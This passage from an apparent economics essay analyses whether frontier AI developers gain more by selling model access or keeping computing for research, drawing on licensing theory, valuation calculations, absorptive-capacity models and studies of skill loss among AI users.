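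| Revenue per dollar of computing sold (R/c) | Break-even g, delay of 6 months | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 6.7 | 3.79 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

An 85% margin on serving corresponds to the last row, since each dollar of revenue requires 15 cents of computing, which makes R/c about 6.7. Anthropic's overall ratio of $1.72 is the wrong number here because it also counts computing that wasn't sold to customers. But 6.7 is too high, because R should be the revenue left after cloud fees and support staff, and c should be what the developer pays for replacement computing. If that computing costs twice as much because it has to be bought at short notice, R/c falls to about 3.3.

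The delay between making a sale and adding computers matters as much as the profit margin on the sale. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank can rent more computers before its customers pay, unless there are none to rent. When computing is scarce everywhere, sales revenue still helps one company outbid another, which adds to its lead even if the total amount of computing stays the same.

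The rate g is the hardest number to know. It would be high if research done today made all later research faster, which is what Anthropic is aiming for. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. In its amended prospectus, the company also warns that AI may soon speed up its progress enough to trigger a threshold in its safety policy. If research computing lost half its value every four months, g would be about 2.1. At an 85% margin, a developer should then keep the hour for research if the delay is one year, but sell it if the delay is six months.

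A developer usually does best to split its hours between research and sales. The first thousand hours of research go to the most promising experiments and the last thousand to much weaker ones, so the developer can gain by moving hours from research to sales until the next hour is worth the same in both.

The formula also leaves out what the buyer gains. If L is the lead the seller loses for each hour sold, measured in hours of research, selling helps the seller's lead only if (R/c) × e^(−gT) is greater than 1 + L. With R/c = 2, a one-year delay and g = 0.5, the left side is 1.21. A sale to a bank easily meets this condition because L is near zero. A sale to a competing developer fails if L is more than about a fifth of an hour. Economists who study licensing have worked out when a sale to a competitor can still be profitable.

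### The short period of high margins

So far R has been a fixed number, but a developer can charge a high price only while few others offer anything as good. In June 2026, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developers spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and earn back much of the money in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (*35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, quoted in Willison 2026). Ball was objecting to government restrictions on who may use new models, and he warned that each week of delay uses up part of that window. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred approved companies.

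As an illustration, suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $200 million a week, after serving costs, until a rival matches it 20 weeks after release. It earns $4 billion in that time, for a profit of $1 billion. If the developer releases it four weeks late and the rival still arrives on the same date, it earns $3.2 billion, and the profit falls to $200 million. A developer that used the model privately for all 20 weeks before selling it would face competition from the first day of sales.

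Anthropic's accounts partly support Ball. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models that are at most six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). Its growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. But customers may be moving from old Claude models to new ones, which would produce the same high share without any competition. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts were also modest, costing Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue. Its margins shrank mainly because computing was expensive.

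Prices may be falling faster elsewhere. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to models from many developers. Its customers processed nearly twice as many tokens with OpenAI's models in July 2026 as in June, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15%.

### The revenue that valuations depend on

Investors' willingness to finance a leader depends on what they think it will earn much later. Peterson worked backwards from the prices that investors paid, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, to the revenue that would justify them. In the main version of the calculation, the price V equals

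V = Σ Sₜmₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + S₁₀m₁₀(1 + h)/((r − h)(1 + r)¹⁰),

where the sum runs over the first ten years. Sₜ is revenue in year t and mₜ is the share of it left as cash after all costs, including research and new computers. The discount rate r expresses how much less investors value money that comes a year later. The last term is the value of everything after year ten, when cash grows at the rate h.

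Peterson starts from annual revenue of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. The cash margin rises steadily from −10% to its final level, and growth after year ten is 2%.

| | Discount rate 15%, final margin 25% | Discount rate 10%, final margin 40% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in year ten | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue in year ten | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
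| Combined | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |
| Share of a $5 trillion market for AI software and services | 56% | 15% |

In the more demanding case, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41%. About three quarters of the value comes from after year ten. If investors count only half of that later value because they doubt that the companies will keep their position, the required revenue rises by about 63%. The $5 trillion market is also an assumption, and if the market is half that size, the two companies need twice the share of it.

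Both companies have grown faster than this so far. Anthropic's sales pace rose by about 70% between May and October. But its valuation has also risen, to roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. When Peterson assumed valuations of $2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.43 trillion for OpenAI, the combined requirement was $5.4 trillion in the demanding case and $1.4 trillion in the easier one.

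Peterson concludes that selling access to models could bring in enough money, but only under demanding assumptions. If it doesn't, the companies could still afford research for a while, but investors would ask for a larger share of the company each time they invested. This risk gives a leader a reason to look for income beyond subscriptions and metered access.

The alternatives include advertising, payment for results, royalties and shares in other businesses. Peterson describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in an automated laboratory, cutting the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and nobody has said whether OpenAI gets a share of the proceeds. Selling results reveals less than any other form of sale, and it might also let a developer keep more of the profit. *Who Will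 Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) also lists using AI inside the company to earn money indirectly, for example by targeting advertisements better.

But these businesses often compete with the customers who provide today's revenue. After Anthropic released a legal product, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

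### From money to better models

Revenue adds to a technical lead only if the computing it buys makes models better. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing, has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

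These statements are consistent if most of the computing goes to finding better methods rather than to the final training run. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $170 million, which is just over 2% of the $7.3 billion that Anthropic appears to have spent on research and other computing in a single quarter. The chip figures are assumptions, and a year's research includes several models and many failed runs, but even if the cost were five times as high, most of the money would be left for other work.

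Kaplan has seen Anthropic's internal numbers, so this is good evidence about Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much another billion dollars of experiments would achieve. Moonshot is only a short time behind even though China has much less computing power, which suggests that a large advantage in computing can produce a fairly small lead in time.

How much revenue adds to the seller's lead also depends on what the seller spends it on. If it mostly paid for ever larger training runs, a follower would have to spend as much to match the model. If it mostly pays for finding better methods, the follower may be able to get those methods for less, for example by hiring one of the leader's researchers, though it will still need its own computers to use them.

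## When economic theory says an innovator should license to a competitor

A licence gives another company the right to use an invention in return for payment. Big chemical and semiconductor companies have licensed to competitors for decades, although the usual advice to inventors was to keep the technology from competitors and sell the product themselves. Texas Instruments took in more than $1.8 billion in royalties from 1986 to 1993, roughly as much as its net income for those years. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999; published in a journal in 2003) presents a model to explain why companies license to competitors.

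In their model, the licensor collects part of the licensee's profit as fees, which they call the revenue effect. The licence also creates a competitor, and the profit the licensor loses to that competitor is the rent dissipation effect. Licensing is profitable if the fees exceed this loss plus the cost of arranging the deal.

Let π(N) be the profit of each company when N similar companies are in the market. If a licensor can collect everything its licensee earns, a licence changes its income by

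2π(N + 1) − π(N).

Suppose N companies can each make a unit for 20, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. Each chooses its output assuming the others won't change theirs, which economists call Cournot competition. Each company earns a profit of (80/(N + 1))².

| Companies in the market | Profit of each before the licence | Licence revenue | Licensor's loss from competition | Net gain |
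|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 711 | 889 | −178 |
| 2 | 711 | 400 | 311 | 89 |
| 3 | 400 | 256 | 144 | 112 |
| 4 | 256 | 178 | 78 | 100 |

A monopolist that licenses gives up 889 in profit to collect 711 in license fees. With two companies already in the market, the licensor gives up 311 and collects 400. The other company also loses 311, but the licensor doesn't bear that loss.

The other company can do the same. If each sells one licence, each earns 512 including fees, less than the 711 each would earn if neither licensed. Both still license, because a company that refuses while the other licenses earns only 400.

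Real licensors usually get only part of the licensee's profit. In this example, the licensor needs at least 78% of it to break even when two companies are already in the market, 56% when there are three and 44% when there are four. More rivals therefore make licensing more likely, but in a crowded market a new entrant earns so little that the fee may not cover the cost of the lawyers and the engineers who transfer the technology.

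Companies are also more likely to license when competing products are similar. If the products differ, a licensee mostly takes customers from its own licensor. Arora and Fosfuri found this pattern in the chemical industry, where companies licensed widely in petrochemicals and air separation but much less in pharmaceuticals. The best AI models are fairly close substitutes, and OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same price per token for theirs. If the theory is right, both should sell even to competitors, and they do. But a developer that needed the money would do the same.

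Some evidence suggests that the losses from competition are real. *I never promised you a rose garden* found that companies that licensed out valuable technology had slower growth in market share and demanded stronger payment terms to compensate. Licensing may have caused them to lose customers, or they may have licensed because they already expected to lose some.

### A fixed fee between two companies

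The table above assumes that the companies already have equally good technology, but an AI leader's customer starts out behind. Suppose two companies both had a unit cost of 40 until one, the leader, found a method that cuts it to 20. The price is still 100 minus total output.

If the leader makes q₁ units and the rival makes q₂, the leader earns (80 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ and the rival earns (60 − q₁ − q₂)q₂. The leader's best output is (80 − q₂)/2 and the rival's is (60 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when the leader makes 33.3 units and the rival makes 13.3, so the leader earns 1,111 and the rival earns 178.

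Now the leader licenses the method for a fixed fee. Both companies have a unit cost of 20, so each makes 26.7 units and earns 711 before the fee. The rival would have earned 178 without the license, so it will pay up to 533, and the leader can earn up to 1,244 in total. The leader needs a fee of at least 400 to avoid losing money on the deal.

A bigger advantage can make the licence a bad idea. If c is the gap between the two companies' unit costs, licensing at the highest possible fee changes the leader's income by

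5c(32 − c)/9.

That is a gain of 133 at a gap of 20, but the gain disappears at a gap of 32. Beyond that, the rival is so weak that letting it match the leader's unit cost would lose the leader more profit than the rival could pay for the license. At a gap of 40, the rival's unit cost is 60, the price a monopolist with a unit cost of 20 would charge, so the rival leaves the market. The leader earns 1,600 alone, compared with at most 1,422 from licensing.

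*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds the same pattern in a model that also includes the research stage. Equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations for a fixed fee but keep major ones to themselves. If AI developers sold only for fixed fees, a leader might sell while it was a few months ahead and stop once it could drive its customers out of business.

### A charge for each unit

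The leader could instead charge the rival 20 for each unit it makes with the new method. The rival saves 20 on production and pays 20 to the leader, so it still makes 13.3 units. The leader keeps its original profit of 1,111 and collects another 267.

| | Price | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's income | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 53 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 1,111 | 178 |
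| Fixed fee of 533 | 47 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 1,244 | 178 |
| Charge of 20 per unit | 53 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 1,378 | 178 |

A royalty makes money for the licensor at any gap below 40, including gaps between 32 and 40, where a fixed fee loses money. Wang (1998) explains in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* that this is because the licensor keeps its cost advantage over the licensee. Consumers gain nothing because the price stays at 53.

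An inventor that doesn't make the product has no cost advantage to protect. Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent*, showed that such an inventor earns more from a fixed fee than from a per-unit royalty, because a royalty makes licensees produce less. Colombo, Filippini and Sen (2022), in *Patent Licensing and Capacity in a Cournot Model*, connect the cases of inventors that make the product and inventors that don't by limiting how much the inventor can produce.

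Suppose the leader in the example can make only 5 units. It earns 238 without a licence, 788 with a charge of 20 per unit, and 838 with a fixed fee. The fixed fee earns the leader more than that charge whenever its capacity is below 10 units. A leader short of capacity may even license an invention that would otherwise drive the rival out, because it can't serve the whole market itself.

AI developers are often short of computing power, and selling metered access doesn't solve that problem because the seller still has to run the model. A developer that wanted to use other companies' chips would have to let those companies host the model, perhaps by licensing the weights to them. A shortage of chips can therefore push a leader towards the form of sale that reveals the most about its model.

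### How metered access resembles a per-unit licence

A price per token works like the charge of 20. A company that builds a coding agent on someone else's model pays for every token the agent uses, while the model's developer pays only for the computing. If Anthropic's serving costs are 15% of what it charges, as SemiAnalysis estimates, a competing coding product pays $40 for a million output tokens that cost Anthropic about $6. The real difference is smaller when computing is scarce, because Anthropic can't sell the tokens it uses in its own product.

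The economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* describes petrochemical licences that leave the buyer dependent on the licensor for a catalyst. The buyer can't work out how to make the catalyst by analysing it, and may have to close its plant if the licensor stops supplying the catalyst. An AI customer depends on the seller's computers in much the same way, although a competitor can learn more from a model's answers than from a catalyst.

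In the worked example, a rival that stops paying immediately returns to a unit cost of 40, but an API customer might learn something while it pays. Suppose a year of using the method teaches the rival to reach a unit cost of 20 on its own. The leader earns an extra 267 that year, but after that it earns 711 a year, instead of the 1,111 it would have earned without selling. If the rival gets only halfway, to a unit cost of 30, the leader can still sell to it at a charge of 10 and earn 1,100 a year, only slightly less than if it had never sold.

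The leader in the example also knows exactly what the method is worth to its only customer. An API seller usually posts one price for everybody. If a model saves one customer $5 on a task, another $20 and another $60, a seller charging $20 per task earns nothing from the first customer, and the third keeps $40 of the savings. Large customers can negotiate, but the seller still has to guess what they would pay.

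Competition between sellers lowers the price further. Suppose another developer offers the rival an equally good method for 12 per unit. If the leader refuses to sell, the rival buys elsewhere and the leader earns 940. If the leader matches the price and wins the sale, it earns 1,164. Selling is still more profitable, but the rival's profit is now 348, almost double what it was. The rival would make that gain even if the leader refused to sell.

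### Other reasons to license

A leader may license its method to discourage a rival from doing its own research, as Gallini (1984) described in *Deterrence by market sharing*. In the example, suppose the rival could spend 300 on a project with a one-in-four chance of cutting its unit cost to zero. Success would raise its profit from 178 to 1,600, so the project is worth 356 on average, more than it costs, and the rival goes ahead. If the rival already has the leader's method for a fixed fee, success would raise its profit only from 711 to 1,600. The project is then worth 222 on average, and the rival drops it.

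A charge of 20 per unit does not have this effect, because the rival still earns only 178 and still wants a better method of its own. With this project available, the leader can expect 1,189 from a fixed fee but only 1,133 from the charge per unit, which reverses the earlier ranking. Metered access has the same weakness, because customers who pay for every token have a continuing reason to develop a cheaper model, and those with the largest bills have the most to gain.

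A patent holder can also use licences to choose its future competitors. In Rockett (1990), *Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing*, a strong and a weak company are both waiting for a patent to expire. By licensing the weak one early, the patent holder can fill the market before the strong one enters. In the worked example, a strong entrant with a unit cost of 20 would earn 711 against the patent holder alone, but only 506 if a weak company with a unit cost of 30 were already there. If entry costs 600, the strong company stays out, and the patent holder earns 900 instead of 711. AI leaders have no patent expiry date to plan around, but they know open models tend to catch up within months. Rockett's logic implies that they should give their best terms to companies that are unlikely to train their own models.

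A seller sometimes needs a competitor to reassure buyers about later prices. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) examines products that are expensive to set up. Suppose a bank values an AI service at 100 a year for two years, but connecting it to the bank's systems costs 130. Once the bank has paid for setup, the seller can charge the full 100 in the second year. The bank foresees this and won't sign unless the seller pays it 30 at the start. If a second supplier will hold the second-year price to 40, the bank will sign at any first-year price up to 30. When setup is cheap, a first-year discount is usually enough without a second supplier.

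Offering one model through several cloud companies gives the bank little of this protection if the developer still controls the price. The bank needs a different developer whose model can do the same job. A leader may therefore benefit from having a competitor a few months behind, at least while customers are deciding whether to rebuild their work around AI.

*Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter* (Economides, 1994) shows that an innovator can gain by giving its technology away to competitors if the product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Buyers expect a monopolist to restrict output and keep prices high, so they expect a small network and won't pay much to join. When there are competitors, buyers have reason to expect a large network and will pay more.

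His formulas can be applied to the same market, with a leader that sets its output before the others. If each unit sold adds 0.8 to what buyers will pay for every unit, the leader earns 4,444 alone, 5,000 with one competitor that pays nothing for its licence, and 4,800 with two. If each unit adds only 0.5, the leader does best alone. In 1987 IBM kept its new design for connecting computer parts proprietary, but few other firms made compatible components, and in 1989 it offered the design for free.

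Something similar may explain why the Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges for hosting them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen by August 2026. Tools and skills that spread with those models could bring Alibaba hosting customers. But the number of published models is a poor measure of the network effect, since many may have few users. Customers can also run Qwen models on another company's computers.

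Finally, an inventor may lack what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner to the American market in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece advises licensing if the invention is easy to protect and many companies can supply the missing assets. If imitation is easy, the owners of scarce assets tend to get the profit, so the inventor should try to secure those assets.

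An AI developer has no lending business, and it lacks the banking licence, depositors and decades of repayment records that would help it start one. It therefore loses no profit by selling its model to a bank. Most sales of AI services are probably more like this than like licensing to a competitor.

### Complementary assets and switching in AI

AI leaders have scarce assets of their own. In *Old Moats for New Models*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's framework to generative AI. They doubt that patents and secrecy will keep competitors out for long. They expect a few companies to dominate anyway, because those companies control assets that others need:

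- computing power
- systems for serving models to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and other measures of quality
- large amounts of non-public training data
- information from users that improves the model

New companies would then mostly build applications on the leaders' models, as app developers build on smartphones. If that is right, a leader can sell quite freely, because its customers could learn how a model works and still be unable to build one.

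The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Moonshot's short lag suggests that computing power is a weaker barrier than this argument implies. But there are still few leading companies, and they have far more money and computing power than any newcomer. Azoulay and colleagues also hoped that one technology giant, most plausibly Meta, would keep the field open by publishing its models, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights.

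In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), Teece calls AI an enabling technology, one that helps many industries to innovate, and says that the pioneers of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value. He was writing before companies sold general-purpose models by the token, which lets sellers collect revenue from every industry at once. But if he is even roughly right, most of the benefit from selling AI will go to the customers.

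Xu and colleagues study a customer that might switch developers. In their analysis, a leading developer sets its fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A customer adapts the leader's model for its own users, and in the next period a competing developer arrives. Published information makes the leader's model easier to adapt now but also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt later. The customer's experience with the leader's model only makes it easier to stay with the leader.

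The leader's best policy depends on how much the customer learns by using the model. If the customer learns little, the leader publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer switch when the competitor arrives. If the customer learns more, it is worth keeping, so the leader still charges a high fee but publishes less. If the customer learns a lot, the leader cuts the fee to encourage heavy use, and can then publish more because the customer's experience ties it to the leader.

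A rule that forced the leader to publish everything could backfire in that last case. The leader would give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, and the customer might then do less with AI at first than it would have without the rule. This result weakens, and can disappear, if the customer can take its experience to another developer's model.

What a customer learns helps the seller keep that customer if the skills are specific to the seller's model, but helps competitors if the skills work with any model. However, Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, and their customer never tries to build one. They can therefore explain who wins the customer's business, but not whether the sale helps another developer catch up technically.

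### Profitable licences that a government might oppose

These models all assume that a company wants the highest profit, but a government may care more about how strong its country is compared with another. In the two-company example, the leader accepts any fixed fee above 400. At a fee of 450, its income rises by 50, to 1,161, but the rival's profit rises by 83, to 261, so the gap between them falls from 933 to 900. The gap widens only if the fee is above 467, and the leader's share of total profit rises only if the fee is above about 515. A fee between 400 and 467 therefore raises the leader's income but reduces both its lead over the rival and its share of total profit.

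Profit may also be the wrong thing to measure. Even at the highest fee of 533, the rival's output doubles and the leader's falls by a fifth, so the leader's share of production drops from 71% to 50%. If production matters in a war or a trade dispute, the deal leaves the leader's country in a weaker position, even though it raises the company's share of profit. The rival also keeps the method if relations break down, and both companies then earn 711 a year. Under a charge per unit, the rival's output stays the same, and the rival goes back to its old method if the leader cuts it off, unless it has learned the new one.

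Competition at home can make the problem worse. In the first table, one of two companies gains 89 by licensing to a newcomer, while the other loses 311. If both are American and the newcomer is foreign, American companies' total income falls from 1,422 to 1,200, or to 1,024 if both license. Neither company would stop licensing on its own, so a government might want to restrict both. But the extra competition from the first licence also lowers the price from 47 to 40, which is worth 378 to buyers, more than the 222 that the two companies lose. If most of those buyers are American too, a government that blocked the licence to hold back another country would make its own country poorer.

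## Whether buying AI services teaches customers to build AI

In one of the licensing examples, a rival paid for a method for a year, learned it and stopped paying. An AI customer could do the same only if using a model taught it to build one, but using and building models take very different skills. A bank that sends thousands of loan files to a model learns which ones the model misreads, how to word the instructions, and when a loan officer should check the answer. It doesn't learn how to choose training data, keep thousands of chips running for weeks, or work out why a training run went wrong. Airlines, similarly, have flown jets since the 1950s and still buy them from a few manufacturers.

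Yet some customers of AI developers do go on to build models. Most of them had research staff before they started buying.

### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a company's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. They gave the example of an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

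Companies build absorptive capacity largely by doing research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put this into a formula, which Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates. In slightly simplified notation, it is

z = M + γ(θR + T).

Here z is the knowledge a company gains in a period and M is its own research. R is its rivals' research, θ is the share of it that becomes available to others, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university papers. Absorptive capacity is γ, the share of this available knowledge that the company can use. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M, but more slowly as M grows. Dreyfus sets it at 1 − e^(−M/d), where d measures how hard the knowledge is to learn.

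Suppose a bank and a software company start buying the same AI service, and z counts only knowledge of how to build AI. As illustrative numbers, suppose AI developers' research totals 100 units, 20% of it is available to anyone, and universities add 30 units, so outside knowledge totals 50 units. Assume also that working closely with the service raises the available share of the developers' research to 30%, which brings the total to 60 units. Let d be 10.

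| Customer | Own research (M) | Share absorbed (γ) | Knowledge gained without the service | Knowledge gained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with no research team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank with a small team | 1 | 0.10 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Software company | 10 | 0.63 | 41.6 | 47.9 |

The software company learns 6.3 units from the purchase and the bank without a team learns nothing, even if the bank makes more money from the service. But the software company might decide it now needs fewer researchers. If it cuts its research from 10 to 6, it gains only 33.1 units, less than if it had never bought the service. Any cut of more than about 18% outweighs what it learned from the purchase.

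Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, point out a weakness in the formula. The share a company absorbs depends only on its own research, however much there is to absorb. Under the formula, if rivals publish twice as much, a team of the same size takes in twice as much. Leahy and Neary prefer a version by Kamien and Zang in which usable knowledge grows more slowly than the supply. With its difficulty setting at one middling value, doubling rivals' research raises what a company can use by only 41%. That seems closer to AI, where a team of ten can't read twice as many papers just because twice as many appear.

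Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using data from 1975 to 1977. They had no direct measure of absorptive capacity, so they looked at research spending. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. The results mostly fit this prediction. Research spending rose more with the importance of knowledge from universities, which companies have to adapt to their own needs, than with the importance of knowledge from equipment suppliers, which is nearly ready to use. This evidence is indirect, because other differences between industries could produce the same pattern.

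An AI service resembles the equipment in that comparison. The seller designs it so that customers need no specialised knowledge, and the better the design, the less reason they have to hire researchers.

A customer could hire technical staff later, but Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company could simply buy absorptive capacity. New technical staff take a long time to become useful because they don't know the company's routines, needs and people. This is probably less of an obstacle in AI, because a training technique that works at one company often works at another. But a bank that wants its own model needs people who know which of its loans went bad and why, and new staff would still have to learn that.

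They also described an extreme case they called lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field can't tell which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to start again. By the time it sees a reason, catching up costs more. A bank that closes its machine-learning group because a purchased model beats the group's work may be making a sensible decision that it can't easily reverse.

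### Companies that bought technology

In *R&D and Technology Transfer*, Hu, Jefferson and Qian (2005) studied large and medium-sized Chinese industrial companies. They estimated how much in-house research, bought technology and foreign investment each contributed to productivity, and whether combining them contributed anything extra. They found that in-house research and bought technology were complements, meaning that a purchase did more for a company that also did research.

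That fits the formula, but using a technology more productively doesn't mean being able to develop its next version. A steelworks with good engineers can run an imported furnace better and still be unable to design one. Well-managed companies may also do more research and choose better technology, which would make research and technology look more complementary than they are.

Other studies support this. Leahy and Neary cite work on industries in thirteen OECD countries and a finding that local companies learn most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them is small. This complicates the assumption behind the leakage term in the earlier model of the gap, that a follower further behind catches up faster because it has more to learn.

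Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, write the growth that a country gets from imitation as

m(1/a − 1),

where a is its productivity as a fraction of the leader's and m is how intensively it imitates. With m at 0.1, a country at half the leader's level grows by 10% and one at a quarter grows by 30%. But imitation also takes skilled people, and a country further behind needs more of them. If the weaker country manages an m of only 0.03, it grows by 9% and falls further behind the other. Applied to companies, this would mean that know-how leaks mainly to customers that are already close to the leader.

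### What employees learn when AI does the work

A customer's absorptive capacity depends on its staff, and using AI can change how much they learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 people, most of whom had been programming for at least seven years. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

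The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent more than 30% of their time writing questions for the assistant. Shen and Tamkin did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result went against their sponsor's commercial interest.

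They watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
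| Began by asking questions, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |

These differences are large, but only 26 people had the assistant, so each row describes just a few of them. They also chose how they worked, and the more curious or able ones may have chosen to ask for explanations.

Newer experiments support the idea that how people use AI affects their skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and then took the assistant away. People who had asked for help did worse afterwards, but how much they had reasoned for themselves predicted their skill better than how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an assistant when they got feedback that made them reflect on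 how they were using it. A company that wants its staff to learn can therefore give them such feedback, at some loss of speed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) analyses the same trade-off, in which keeping a worker involved in a task that AI does better reduces an employer's output now but preserves the skill for later.

The evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker. In one study, doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

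*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring lost skill by comparing how well people decide without AI after a period of using it with how well they would have decided had they never used it. Comparing AI-assisted work with unassisted exams doesn't measure lost skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes.

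None of these studies measures whether an organisation can train a model. They test individuals, mostly within hours, on puzzles, quizzes and medical images. Averages across staff may also mislead here. If 10,000 of a bank's employees became worse at reading loan files while a dozen of its engineers became good at training models, the engineers would matter more to an AI developer watching for future competitors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a tool to teams in random order and tracking over time how well they work without it. A similar study that measured the quality of the models the teams trained would come much closer to answering the question.

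### How a customer becomes a model builder

Customers that learn to build AI usually start by saving their requests, the model's answers and their employees' corrections. These records give them examples of good and bad work that no outsider has. They can turn some of these examples into evaluations, which are tests that score any model on the customer's own tasks. They can then fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on specialised examples. If the tuned model scores well enough, they move some of their work to it and pay their supplier less. A few go on to train a model from scratch.

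How far a customer goes toward building its own AI often depends on its volume of work. Suppose the bank in the opening example pays $1 to process a loan file. A tuned open model would do it for 15 cents, but the bank would also need a team and equipment costing $2 million a year. At one million files a year, the bank should keep buying. At five million, running its own model would cost $2.75 million instead of $5 million. The break-even point is about 2.4 million files. If the supplier halves its price, that rises to 5.7 million, so a seller can delay this kind of competition by giving up revenue.

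Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, built its business on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, then trained its own. In March 2026 it acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot, and said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model had gone into that base. The general ability to write code therefore came from an open model, and Cursor's training adapted it to the product. The suppliers' contribution is harder to determine. Their models helped Cursor attract programmers, and Cursor learned from how those programmers used the product what a good coding agent has to do. If the suppliers had refused to sell to Cursor, it would have lost that help but could still have used the open model.

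Microsoft, a customer and partner of OpenAI, released seven models of its own, the MAI models, in June 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that Microsoft had built them from the ground up and avoided distillation for most of the process. At the very end, however, it used its rights to OpenAI's technology, including a form of distillation, and got some of its performance gains that way. Nadella said Microsoft had five years of this access left.

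An ordinary customer has no such rights, so Microsoft's experience is little evidence of what customers learn from using an API. Microsoft also had researchers, data centres and its own coding product long before it built these models. Even so, building them meant giving up some sales. Nadella said that Microsoft was short of computing power and was turning away some AI start-ups that wanted to rent chips, partly to supply its own applications and research.

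The interviewer also asked whether Microsoft had become complacent by handing too much over to OpenAI. Nadella replied that the partnership had got Microsoft started and that there was now much more competition. His answer doesn't settle whether, without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had good models sooner or would have had less reason to build them.

### Token capital and the dependent customer

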